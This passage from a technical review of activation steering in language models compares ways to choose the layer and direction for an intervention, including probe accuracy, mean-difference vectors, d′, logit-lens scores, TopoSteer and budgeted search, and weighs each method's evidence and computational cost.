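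A late change can also affect the output in principle. Adding a vector after the last layer directly changes the token scores by the output matrix times that vector, apart from rescaling. If steering there does nothing, the vector probably does not raise the scores of words that express the emotion. Wang and colleagues computed their vectors from activations averaged over all the tokens of an input, which may not resemble the activations a model uses to pick its next word. Sadeghi and Becker found that layer 28 of 32 was the best for steering sentiment in LLaMA. They measured the probability of positive words immediately after the prompt, which a late change could affect more easily than the tone of a whole response.

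### A formula with two factors

Wang and colleagues turned the idea into a formula for the steering effect at layer L:

steer(L) ∝ max(0, p(L) − θ) × max(0, L_max − L − τ).

Here p(L) is the probe's accuracy at layer L, and L_max is the number of the last layer. The first factor is positive only where the probe's accuracy exceeds a threshold θ. The second is the number of layers remaining after layer L, minus a minimum τ. Steering should therefore work best where a concept is already readable and enough layers remain. The values of θ and τ were tuned separately for each model.

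| Model | θ | τ | Predicted best layer | Measured best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.54 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 0.24 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 0.24 | 0 | 10 | 19 |

The two successes are weak evidence because the formula has two adjustable numbers per model and only one peak to match. The fitted values also differ greatly between the models. With τ = 14, steering in Phi-4 should have no effect from layer 17 onward, whereas in Qwen2.5-Omni the formula allows an effect up to the second-to-last layer.

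The failure on MiniCPM is more informative because no choice of θ and τ could have prevented it. After the layer where the probe is most accurate, the first factor never exceeds its value there and the second keeps shrinking, so the formula cannot place the steering peak after the probe peak. In MiniCPM, steering peaked nine layers after the probe. Steering also peaked later than the probe in all three of Sadeghi and Becker's sentiment tests, so the formula cannot be right for those either.

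Wang and colleagues suggest that the missing third factor is a model-specific depth before which steering doesn't work, even if the concept is readable. This could explain the MiniCPM result. But unless this depth can be measured independently, it would be another parameter to fit.

### The best probe points in a different direction

Even at a single layer, the direction that classifies best is generally not the mean difference. Let Δμ be the mean difference between two classes of examples, and let Σ be the covariance matrix that describes how activations vary within a class. A probe with weights w gives each activation the score w·h. The average scores of the two classes differ by w·Δμ, and the scores within a class have variance wᵀΣw. To separate the classes well, the gap must be large compared with the spread, so the best probe maximizes

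(w·Δμ)² / (wᵀΣw).

Setting the derivative to zero gives Σw ∝ Δμ, or w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ. If activations vary equally in all directions, Σ⁻¹ only rescales Δμ, so the probe and the mean difference point in the same direction. Otherwise, the probe gives relatively less weight than the mean difference does to directions in which activations vary a lot, and more to directions in which they vary little.

An invented example with two independent coordinates shows how large the tilt can be. For each coordinate, the probe's weight is the difference between the class averages divided by the variance.

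| | Difference between classes | Standard deviation | Probe weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate 1 | 4 | 4 | 4/16 = 0.25 |
| Coordinate 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1/0.25 = 4 |

The mean difference points mostly along coordinate 1 and the probe almost entirely along coordinate 2. The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.30, or an angle of about 72 degrees. If both classes are normally distributed, the probe has an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.77 for the mean difference.

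The better classifier is a strange direction for a push. Adding a vector of length 1 along the probe's weights moves coordinate 2 by two of its standard deviations and leaves coordinate 1 nearly unchanged. Real examples of the two classes differ mainly in coordinate 1. The algebra makes the same point in general. The covariance between the activations and the probe's score is Σ_h w, where Σ_h = Σ + π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ is the covariance of all examples together and π is the share of them in one class. Substituting w = Σ⁻¹Δμ gives

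Σ_h w = (1 + π(1 − π)ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ)Δμ,

which is a multiple of Δμ. When the probe's score rises from one ordinary example to another, the activation therefore moves on average along the mean difference, not along the probe's weights.

### How much the direction matters

Sadeghi and Becker tested a range of directions at one layer per model. The directions had the form (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, where I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction close to the best classifier, and a very large λ gives the mean difference. They compared the directions with side effects held equal.

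For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best probe had an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. But the mean difference was better for steering. For truthfulness, the best probe steered only 21% as strongly as the mean difference in LLaMA, 25% in Qwen and 64% in Gemma.

They could partly predict these figures by assuming that only the component of a push along Δμ affects behaviour. Near the best probes, the cosine similarity to Δμ was between 0.25 and 0.46, and for the same side effect the probe's vector could be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as the mean difference. The probe should therefore steer truthfulness 38% as strongly as the mean difference in LLaMA and 33% as strongly in Qwen and Gemma. This prediction is close for Qwen and too high for LLaMA. In Gemma, the measured effect was about twice the prediction, so the rest of the probe's direction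 must also influence the answer, or part of the mean difference must not.

For sentiment, the best probes steered about as well as the mean difference in all three models. The probes had used the first 120 words of each review, whereas the steering prompts contained only 24 words of it and a closing phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker repeated the test with the same texts for both, a direction near the best probe steered only 22% to 54% as strongly as the mean difference, down from 76% to 100%. In the same kind of check for truthfulness in Gemma, the probe's direction instead did better relative to the mean difference, steering 1.3 times as strongly, largely because the mean difference lost two thirds of its effect when the instruction was removed from the prompt.

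The size of the gap between the probe and the mean difference therefore depends on details of the prompts, but the overall pattern is much more stable. Across ten layers, three models and two concepts, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best probing directions were in 59 of 60 cases.

All of these comparisons hold the layer fixed, so they do not directly explain why the layer with the best probe can be the wrong one to steer. They do suggest one possible reason, which is that a probe can be very accurate at a layer where the classes differ by a small but very consistent amount, as in coordinate 2 of the example, even if the larger differences that make a good steering vector are noisy or absent there.

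### Later layers can undo a push

A model may also correct a change before it reaches the output. *Stories in Space* used probes to predict how happy, sad or frightening Llama-3.1-8B rated a story after each sentence. The researchers then pushed the model's activations along a probe's weights and checked whether probes at later layers still detected the push. It faded within a few layers unless they applied it at layers 7 to 14 together. They attribute the fading to self-repair, in which later layers compensate for a disturbance.

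Readings from later probes are indirect evidence of self-repair. If later layers represent happiness along a different direction, their probes would stop detecting the push even though nothing had cancelled it. Measuring how much of the added vector remains a few layers later would distinguish self-repair from a change in direction. The success of steering at many layers fits both explanations, because it pushes each layer along that layer's own probe direction. Steering at many layers also adds a larger total push, unless the strength at each layer is reduced to compensate.

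In the same study, whether later layers undid a push seemed to depend on the vector. Adding mean-difference vectors at a single layer did change the ratings, so later layers did not correct every push. These vectors also had less effect on emotions other than the target, although their largest effect on the target was smaller. Probe weights are often poor steering vectors for the reasons in the algebra above, so the weak direction may explain the failure just as well as self-repair does.

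Some changes survive many layers. The removal at layer 5 of Chameleon-7B still affected the answers, even though the 26 later layers could have compensated. Steering two layers does not always work better than steering one. When Wang and colleagues steered 12 pairs of layers, seven pairs had a larger effect on anger than the sum of the two layers' separate effects, but for sadness, six pairs did worse than the best single layer.

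### Information mixed with other abilities

An intervention can fail even at a site the model uses, because the same directions also carry other information the model needs. A weak change then has little effect, while a strong one damages the model's behavior more broadly. This may have happened in the *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking* experiments on BAGEL, which connects separate pathways for understanding and generating images to the same language model.

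The researchers computed the direction of the mean difference between text and image activations for each pathway, then removed it while the model solved text-only problems. Removing the generation pathway's direction lowered accuracy by 16.8 percentage points more on spatial problems than on logical ones. Removing the understanding pathway's direction lowered accuracy by 10.9 points more on logical problems, but this difference was not statistically significant. Yet a probe that used only the position along the understanding pathway's direction was 73% accurate at layer 27, clearly better than probes along random directions.

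The spatial information may have been spread over several directions, but when the researchers removed the 16 main directions in which text and image activations differed, accuracy fell by 19.7 points on spatial problems and by 32.3 on the controls. They conclude that the understanding pathway contains spatial information, but mixed with general abilities. Consistent with this, when they removed the generation pathway's direction and then amplified the understanding pathway's 16 directions, they restored 6.9 points on spatial problems but also raised the controls by 5.1.

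Entangled information is hard to distinguish from information the model doesn't use. If the model ignored the spatial information in the understanding pathway, removing a single direction would also cause no specific harm. Removing 16 directions caused broad damage, but this doesn't show which explanation is right. Those directions accounted for 86% of the variation in the difference between text and image activations, and removing that much could impair a model regardless of where the spatial information was. The generation pathway isn't cleanly separated either, since the same intervention there lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 53.6 points.

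*Stories in Space* provides a milder example. Steering toward sadness worked, but it also raised the model's ratings of anger and lowered its ratings of happiness. How close two emotions were in a map of the model's ratings partly predicted how much steering toward one would affect the other (correlation 0.65). In such a case, the site may be suitable, but a vector for one emotion inevitably affects nearby emotions too.

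### Site, vector or operation

These explanations lead to different remedies. If too few layers remain to act on the change, the intervention has to move to an earlier layer. If the vector points the wrong way, a better vector at the same site should be enough.

| Explanation | Mainly concerns | A test of it |
|---|---|---|
| Override or a dormant direction | Operation | Limit the size of the edit and see whether location starts to matter |
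| Unused information | Site and vector | Remove the information and see whether the output changes |
| Saturated probes | The score used to choose the site | Train probes on a harder comparison |
| Too little computation left | Site | Use an optimized vector at a late layer |
| Tilted probe direction | Vector | Replace the probe's weights with the mean difference |
| Undoing by later layers | Site and vector | Track the added vector through later layers |
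| Entanglement | Site and vector | Compare the target effect at equal side effects |

Experiments that kept the site fixed give the clearest evidence that the operation matters. In the story experiments, mean differences worked where probe weights failed, and in LoFiT, trained vectors far outperformed mean differences. In Chameleon-7B, removing a direction had a large effect, but adding a constant vector to every token did not reliably improve accuracy. The researchers think this is because the position along that direction has to vary from token to token.

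The effect of the site is harder to isolate. Wang et al. and Sadeghi and Becker recomputed the mean difference at every layer, so their sweeps changed both the vector and the site. A layer that looks impossible to steer in such a sweep may only have a poor mean difference, as the attention heads with inaccurate probes did.

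## What predicts a good intervention site better, and at what cost?

The simplest way to choose a layer is to try the intervention at every layer and keep the one that works best on validation data, which are examples set aside for such choices. This measures the intended effect directly, so it needs no assumption about where a behaviour arises. However, it takes a lot of computation. Testing six intervention strengths at each of 32 layers on 100 prompts requires 32 × 6 × 100 = 19,200 generations for one behaviour in one model.

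In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) took about four minutes to generate 100 responses of up to 256 tokens with Gemma-3-27B on one high-end GPU, and half a minute to score them with a second model. At that speed, testing the 192 combinations of layer and strength would take about 14 hours for one behaviour and 12 days for 20. Multiple-choice tests are much faster because the model produces only one token per question.

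A sweep also has sampling error. If half of 100 answers show the behaviour, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so which of two nearly equal layers scores higher is largely chance. The best result from 192 noisy comparisons tends to overstate the true effect, so that effect has to be measured again on new prompts.

Several methods use less compute by scoring each layer before any steering, so researchers only have to steer at the highest-scoring layers.

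### Separation along the steering vector

Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Predictable Steering*, a paper for the 2026 ICML conference, proposed choosing the layer by the discriminability index, d′. They take the examples used to compute the mean difference and find each activation's position along that vector. If m₊ and m₋ are the average positions of the examples with and without the behaviour, and s₊² and s₋² are the variances, then

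d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²)/2).

A d′ of 4 means the two averages are four standard deviations apart. Computing the steering vector already requires these activations, so calculating d′ takes almost no extra compute.

The conference paper reports that d′ reliably identifies the optimal layer for five behaviours in Gemma-2-9B. The fuller study by Hundia and colleagues, which added Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, supports a weaker claim. The layer with the highest d′ matched the accuracy of the best layer in only five of the 15 model-behaviour combinations, including only one of the five for Gemma. The median loss in accuracy was small, at 4 percentage points, or two of the 50 test questions.

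They also tested steering on free text, with GPT-4o-mini scoring the responses. They computed both the vector and d′ from three choices of tokens. The table gives the median share of the best gain kept with each choice.

| Activations used | Layer with the highest d′ | Best of the three highest |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the response | 89% | 100% |
| Last token before the response | 80% | 99% |
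| Last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

Some losses are much larger than the medians. For hallucination in Llama, using the last token before the response, steering at the layer with the highest d′ raised the score from 0.28 to 0.44, while steering at the best layer raised it to 0.97.

### Why d′ might work better than probe accuracy

Probes and d′ both measure how well two classes separate, and their results differ less when judged by the same standard, the share of the best effect that each keeps. The layer with the best probe is seldom the best one to steer, but in Sadeghi and Becker's six cases it kept a median of 76% of the best effect, compared with 83% for the highest d′ in the multiple-choice tests. The studies measured effects differently, so this gap may mean little. Hundia and colleagues also compared d′ only with the full sweep, not with probes, random layers or a fixed layer.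 In Sadeghi and Becker's data, a fixed layer did as well as probing.

There is still a mathematical reason to prefer d′. If Δμ is the mean difference and Σ is the covariance within a class, then

d′² = (Δμ·Δμ)² / (ΔμᵀΣΔμ).

The d′ measure is the same ratio that the best probe maximizes, but calculated along the mean difference instead of the most favourable direction. A probe can therefore be accurate at a layer where d′ is low. In the invented two-coordinate example, the classes are 2.24 standard deviations apart along the probe's weights but 1.06 apart along the mean difference.

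Another advantage is that d′ has no upper limit, so it doesn't saturate as probe accuracy does. For two normal distributions with equal variance, a d′ of 5 corresponds to an accuracy of 99.4%, and a d′ of 10 to practically 100%. In the multiple-choice tests, the highest d′ was between about 5 and 10 for three of the five behaviours.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) defines d′ for positions along either a probe's weights or the mean difference. Computing both versions at every layer and comparing them with the steering effects would show how much the choice of direction matters.

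### A comparison with random layers

Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TopoSteer*, did include random layers. They steered five models toward six personas, such as conscientiousness, using mean differences from about 700 pairs of examples. One of their rules for selecting layers used only discriminability, the share of variance along the steering vector that comes from the difference between classes. For classes of equal size, this share is d′²/(d′² + 4), so it ranks layers in the same order as d′ when both use the same activations.

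They also tested two other rules. LayerNavigator adds the discriminability to the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the steering vector. TopoSteer treats the differences as points, connects them with the shortest possible tree, and uses the tree's length as the score. The table gives the average probability of the answer that fits the persona when they steered a single layer.

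| Model | No steering | Random layer | Discriminability | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 66.7% | 70.5% | 72.8% | 73.8% | 72.8% |
| Llama-8B | 77.6% | 80.0% | 79.7% | 81.3% | 83.4% |
| Qwen-3B | 64.3% | 63.9% | 61.1% | 64.3% | 64.9% |
| Qwen-7B | 85.2% | 85.6% | 85.9% | 85.6% | 85.8% |
| Qwen-32B | 82.7% | 83.1% | 82.8% | 83.4% | 83.2% |

Choosing sites by discriminability did worse than choosing at random in three of the five models, but in two of those the difference was only 0.3 points. The only two differences above half a point, in Llama-3B and Qwen-3B, go in opposite directions. The results therefore don't show that discriminability is reliably better than random choice, or that it is worse. In Qwen-7B and Qwen-32B, steering had so little effect that no selection rule could have done much better than the others.

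LayerNavigator and TopoSteer both beat random choice in all five models, but by more than one point only in the two Llama models. Their scores measure different things. If the examples vary more but the class averages stay the same, TopoSteer's score rises while LayerNavigator's discriminability falls.

### Direction, tokens or models?

Measuring along the steering vector can't fully explain why d′ succeeds, because Nguyen and colleagues' discriminability rule also measures along it. One relevant difference is that Hundia and colleagues tuned the steering strength at every layer, while Nguyen and colleagues used a fixed strength, which can make a good layer look useless.

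The prompts also matter, although they don't clearly explain the disagreement. Nguyen and colleagues used questions with the answers "Yes" and "No", so each pair's difference includes the difference between these two words, and its sign depends on which answer fits the persona. In a balanced dataset, this word difference cancels out of the average, but it can still increase the spread along the steering vector and so lower discriminability. However, Hundia and colleagues balanced their A and B answers in the same way, so the same problem could have affected d′.

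The evidence that the tokens matter is more direct. When Hundia and colleagues changed only which response tokens they used, from an average over all of them to the last one, the share kept by the layer with the highest d′ fell from 89% to 33%. This also changed the steering vectors, so the drop may reflect worse vectors as much as worse scores. The model matters too. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, discriminability did 2.3 points better than random choice in Llama-3B and 2.8 points worse in Qwen-3B on the same tasks.

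### Which behaviours can be steered at all

The separation between a behaviour's examples may be a better predictor of whether the behaviour can be steered than of where to intervene. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 behaviours at layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-chat. Steering had larger effects, and pushed fewer answers the wrong way, for behaviours whose examples were well separated along the steering vector. The same was true when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions. Across all behaviours, steering pushed about a third of answers the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% for individual behaviours.

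These experiments kept the layer fixed, so their results can help someone decide which behaviours are worth trying to steer, but not at which layer. A score that ranks behaviours correctly at layer 13 could still fail to rank the layers for any one behaviour, for example if separation keeps rising at layers too deep for steering to work.

### Reading a layer through the output matrix

Billa scores layers with the logit lens. If W is the model's output matrix, hᵢ is the activation at layer ℓ for prompt i, and tᵢ is the correct next token, the score is the share of prompts for which tᵢ ranks first:

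L(ℓ) = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[argmax(W · norm(hᵢ)) = tᵢ].

Here norm is the model's final rescaling step, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The reasoning is that if later layers pass a steering vector on roughly unchanged, it affects the token scores through the same matrix. Steering should therefore work best where the model already represents the concept in a form the matrix can turn into the right word.

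Billa found that a trained probe in Gemma-2-2B was more than 93% accurate at every layer, but steering at early layers had no effect. The logit-lens score, by contrast, was zero at layers 0 to 15, so it correctly ruled those layers out.

In 12 combinations of model and task, the rank correlation between the score and the steering effect across layers ranged from 0.66 to 0.93. The score and the effect both tend to rise with depth, and after Billa controlled for depth in Gemma-2-2B, the correlation over five tasks was about 0.51. The best layers for those tasks were all between 22 and 24, in a model whose layers are numbered 0 to 25. A fixed late layer would therefore be a much stronger baseline than the middle layer, where steering had no effect on the factual tasks. The results for two of the tasks are also less certain because their steering vectors came from only three or four examples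 of the target answer.

To predict which concepts can be steered, Billa built families of prompts with two possible answers and groups of equal size. Across 24 families, the rank correlation between the highest score at any layer and the largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. For less uniform tasks, it was only 0.18. The high correlations are partly due to families with scores near zero, which can hardly be steered. Without them, the correlation was about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B and at least 0.84 in the other three models.

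Steering can have little effect even on a concept with a high score. Prompts about gender scored 0.50, but steering raised the probability of "she" by only 0.012, since that probability was already about 0.4.

Hundia and colleagues point out that the method requires a known one-token answer, so it doesn't fit behaviours such as sycophancy. It also favours layers where the answer is already visible, whereas the two-factor model favours layers with enough computation left after them. One of the studies behind these approaches measured the probability of the next word, and the other measured the emotional tone of a whole response.

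### Budgeted search over layers and strengths

Robertson and colleagues score layers by how well the examples agree with one another. They combine five pairs of opposing instructions with 100 questions, which gives N = 500 differences. For each one, they take the activations at the last token before the response, where the model has read the instruction but not yet written anything. If v̂ᵢ is a difference rescaled to length 1, the layer's prompt-boundary alignment is the average cosine similarity over all pairs:

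A(ℓ) = (2/(N(N − 1))) Σᵢ<ⱼ v̂ᵢ·v̂ⱼ.

They compute the steering vector from activations averaged over the response, because that steers better. But alignment computed from the response failed to identify the most effective layers in most cases, whereas d′ was most reliable when computed from the response average. The best tokens for scoring layers therefore depend on the score, and may differ from those that give the best vector.

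They use alignment to narrow a search rather than to pick one layer. An algorithm tries combinations of layer and strength, using earlier results to choose the next one. Each trial produces 100 responses and is scored by the average of two ratings from 0 to 100, one for how strongly the responses express the concept and one for coherence. For 20 concepts in three models, the search took an average of 13.7 trials to reach 95% of the best result, and 8.2 when it was limited to the 15 most aligned layers.

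Most of the reduction in trials compared with a full sweep comes from the search algorithm. Even without alignment, it reaches 95% of the best result in about 14 trials instead of 192, and alignment removes another five or six. In practice the reduction is smaller, because nobody knows during a search when it has reached 95%, and Robertson and colleagues ran 50 trials, or 5,000 generations. The 95% figure also overstates the improvement, because coherent text that shows nothing of the concept already scores about 50. If the best result is 90, reaching 95% of it achieves only about 89% of the possible improvement.

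Restricting the search to 15 layers noticeably hurt the result in 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by up to 10.8 points. Those layers included the best one in 75% of cases, compared with about a third for 15 random layers. A fixed block of 15 adjacent layers in each model, chosen in hindsight, could have done even better, containing 53 of the 60 layers (88%) in the listed best settings. Hindsight favours the fixed block, and some of the listed settings use other kinds of vector, but the comparison suggests that a sensible default range is a harder baseline to beat than random layers.

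The restriction mostly failed where the alignment profiles before and during the response were almost unrelated. When their correlation was below 0.2, Robertson and colleagues added the 15 layers with the highest alignment during the response. This raised the share of cases in which the restricted set included the best layer to 83% and reduced the number of cases that lost more than one point from eight to four.

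### How stable is the chosen layer?

A selection method is less useful if small changes in the examples make it choose a different layer. Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, replaced words or changed characters in the training examples, searching for versions with similar meaning on which steering failed. They then recomputed the steering vectors and used LayerNavigator to choose a layer again.

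They report that the chosen layer moved by up to 17 positions, although their detailed results include an average shift of 20. The largest shifts came from vectors computed with principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which activations vary most. With mean differences, the reported average shifts for three models and three tasks ranged from 0.7 to 6.7 layers.

Le and Le also found the best layer in each case by trying every layer. With the original examples and mean differences, LayerNavigator's choice was within two layers of the best in eight of nine cases. With the altered examples, the distance grew in seven of the nine cases and was at least 15 layers in three. The altered examples were designed to make steering fail, so ordinary typing errors would probably do less damage.

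A distance in layers doesn't show how much steering effect is lost, either. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the three models, mean-difference steering changed the average probability of the intended answer by at most 5 percentage points on the four tabulated tasks, even before the attack. With effects this small, noise may largely determine which layer comes out best.

### Testing a prediction by the choice it leads to

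Scores can correlate strongly with effects without leading to good choices. *ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) measures prediction and choice separately. Each test fixes the available measurements, the possible interventions and the loss, then applies the selected intervention to held-out prompts.

One test uses GPT-2 small and prompts in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a book to someone, so the next word should be "Bob". The aim is to find a set of attention heads whose removal reduces the model's preference for "Bob" over "Alice" by a chosen amount. Erramilli measured the average effects of removing 160 sets and fitted models to predict the effects of removing new ones. Allowing groups of heads to interact in the fitted models lowered the average prediction error by 19%, but lowered the loss of the selected sets by only 0.1%.

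The loss of a set m is the average distance between its effect on a prompt and the target t. It can be split into two parts,

R(m) = |μ(m) − t| + J(m),

where μ(m) is the average effect and J(m) is the extra loss caused by variation between prompts. If the target is 1, a set that always has an effect of 1 has no loss, while a set whose effect alternates between 0 and 2 misses by 1 every time. Their average effects are identical, so a model that predicts only averages can't tell them apart.

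When Erramilli fitted the model to predict the loss itself instead of average effects, the selected sets had an 18.5% lower loss. In a similar test on Qwen2.5-7B, the loss was 8.9% lower. In GPT-2, removing the selected sets also gave a lower loss than removing no heads when the target was 1, but a 46% higher loss when the target was 0.5.

These tests choose which heads to remove, but the same problems arise when researchers use a score to choose a layer to steer. An intervention can work well on average but fail on many prompts, and the best choice may be not to intervene. In Qwen-3B, for example, steering at the layer with the highest discriminability worked worse than no steering.

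### What each method needs

The table shows the methods applied to the example with 32 layers, six strengths and 100 prompts. It also includes the gradient analysis that Datta and colleagues use to choose a layer for editing facts.

| Method | Data needed to choose a layer | Gradients | Generations with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sweep | Validation prompts and a way to score the outputs | No | 19,200 |
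| Highest d′ | The labelled examples used for the steering vector | No | 600 |
| Best of the three highest d′ | The same, plus scored outputs | No | 1,800 |
| Logit lens | Prompts with known one-token answers | No | 600 |
| Alignment with a search of 50 trials | Pairs of opposing instructions, questions and scored outputs | No | 5,000 |
| Gradient analysis for fact edits | Old and new answers | Yes | None |

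The 600 generations for d′ and the logit lens are used to tune the intervention strength at the chosen layer, which also requires a way to score the outputs. Computing the logit-lens score takes one ordinary run per prompt plus about 10% more computation. Billa estimates that this is about one-thirtieth of the computation needed to run the model once for each of 32 layers.

Using more compute for steered runs can still improve results. Nguyen and colleagues compared TopoSteer with W2S-Multi, which learns from steered runs which layers to use for each prompt. W2S-Multi raised the probability of the intended answer to an average of 81.3% across five models and one to three steered layers, compared with 78.9% for TopoSteer. W2S-Multi took 15.9 minutes per model for all six tasks, while TopoSteer took 8.4.
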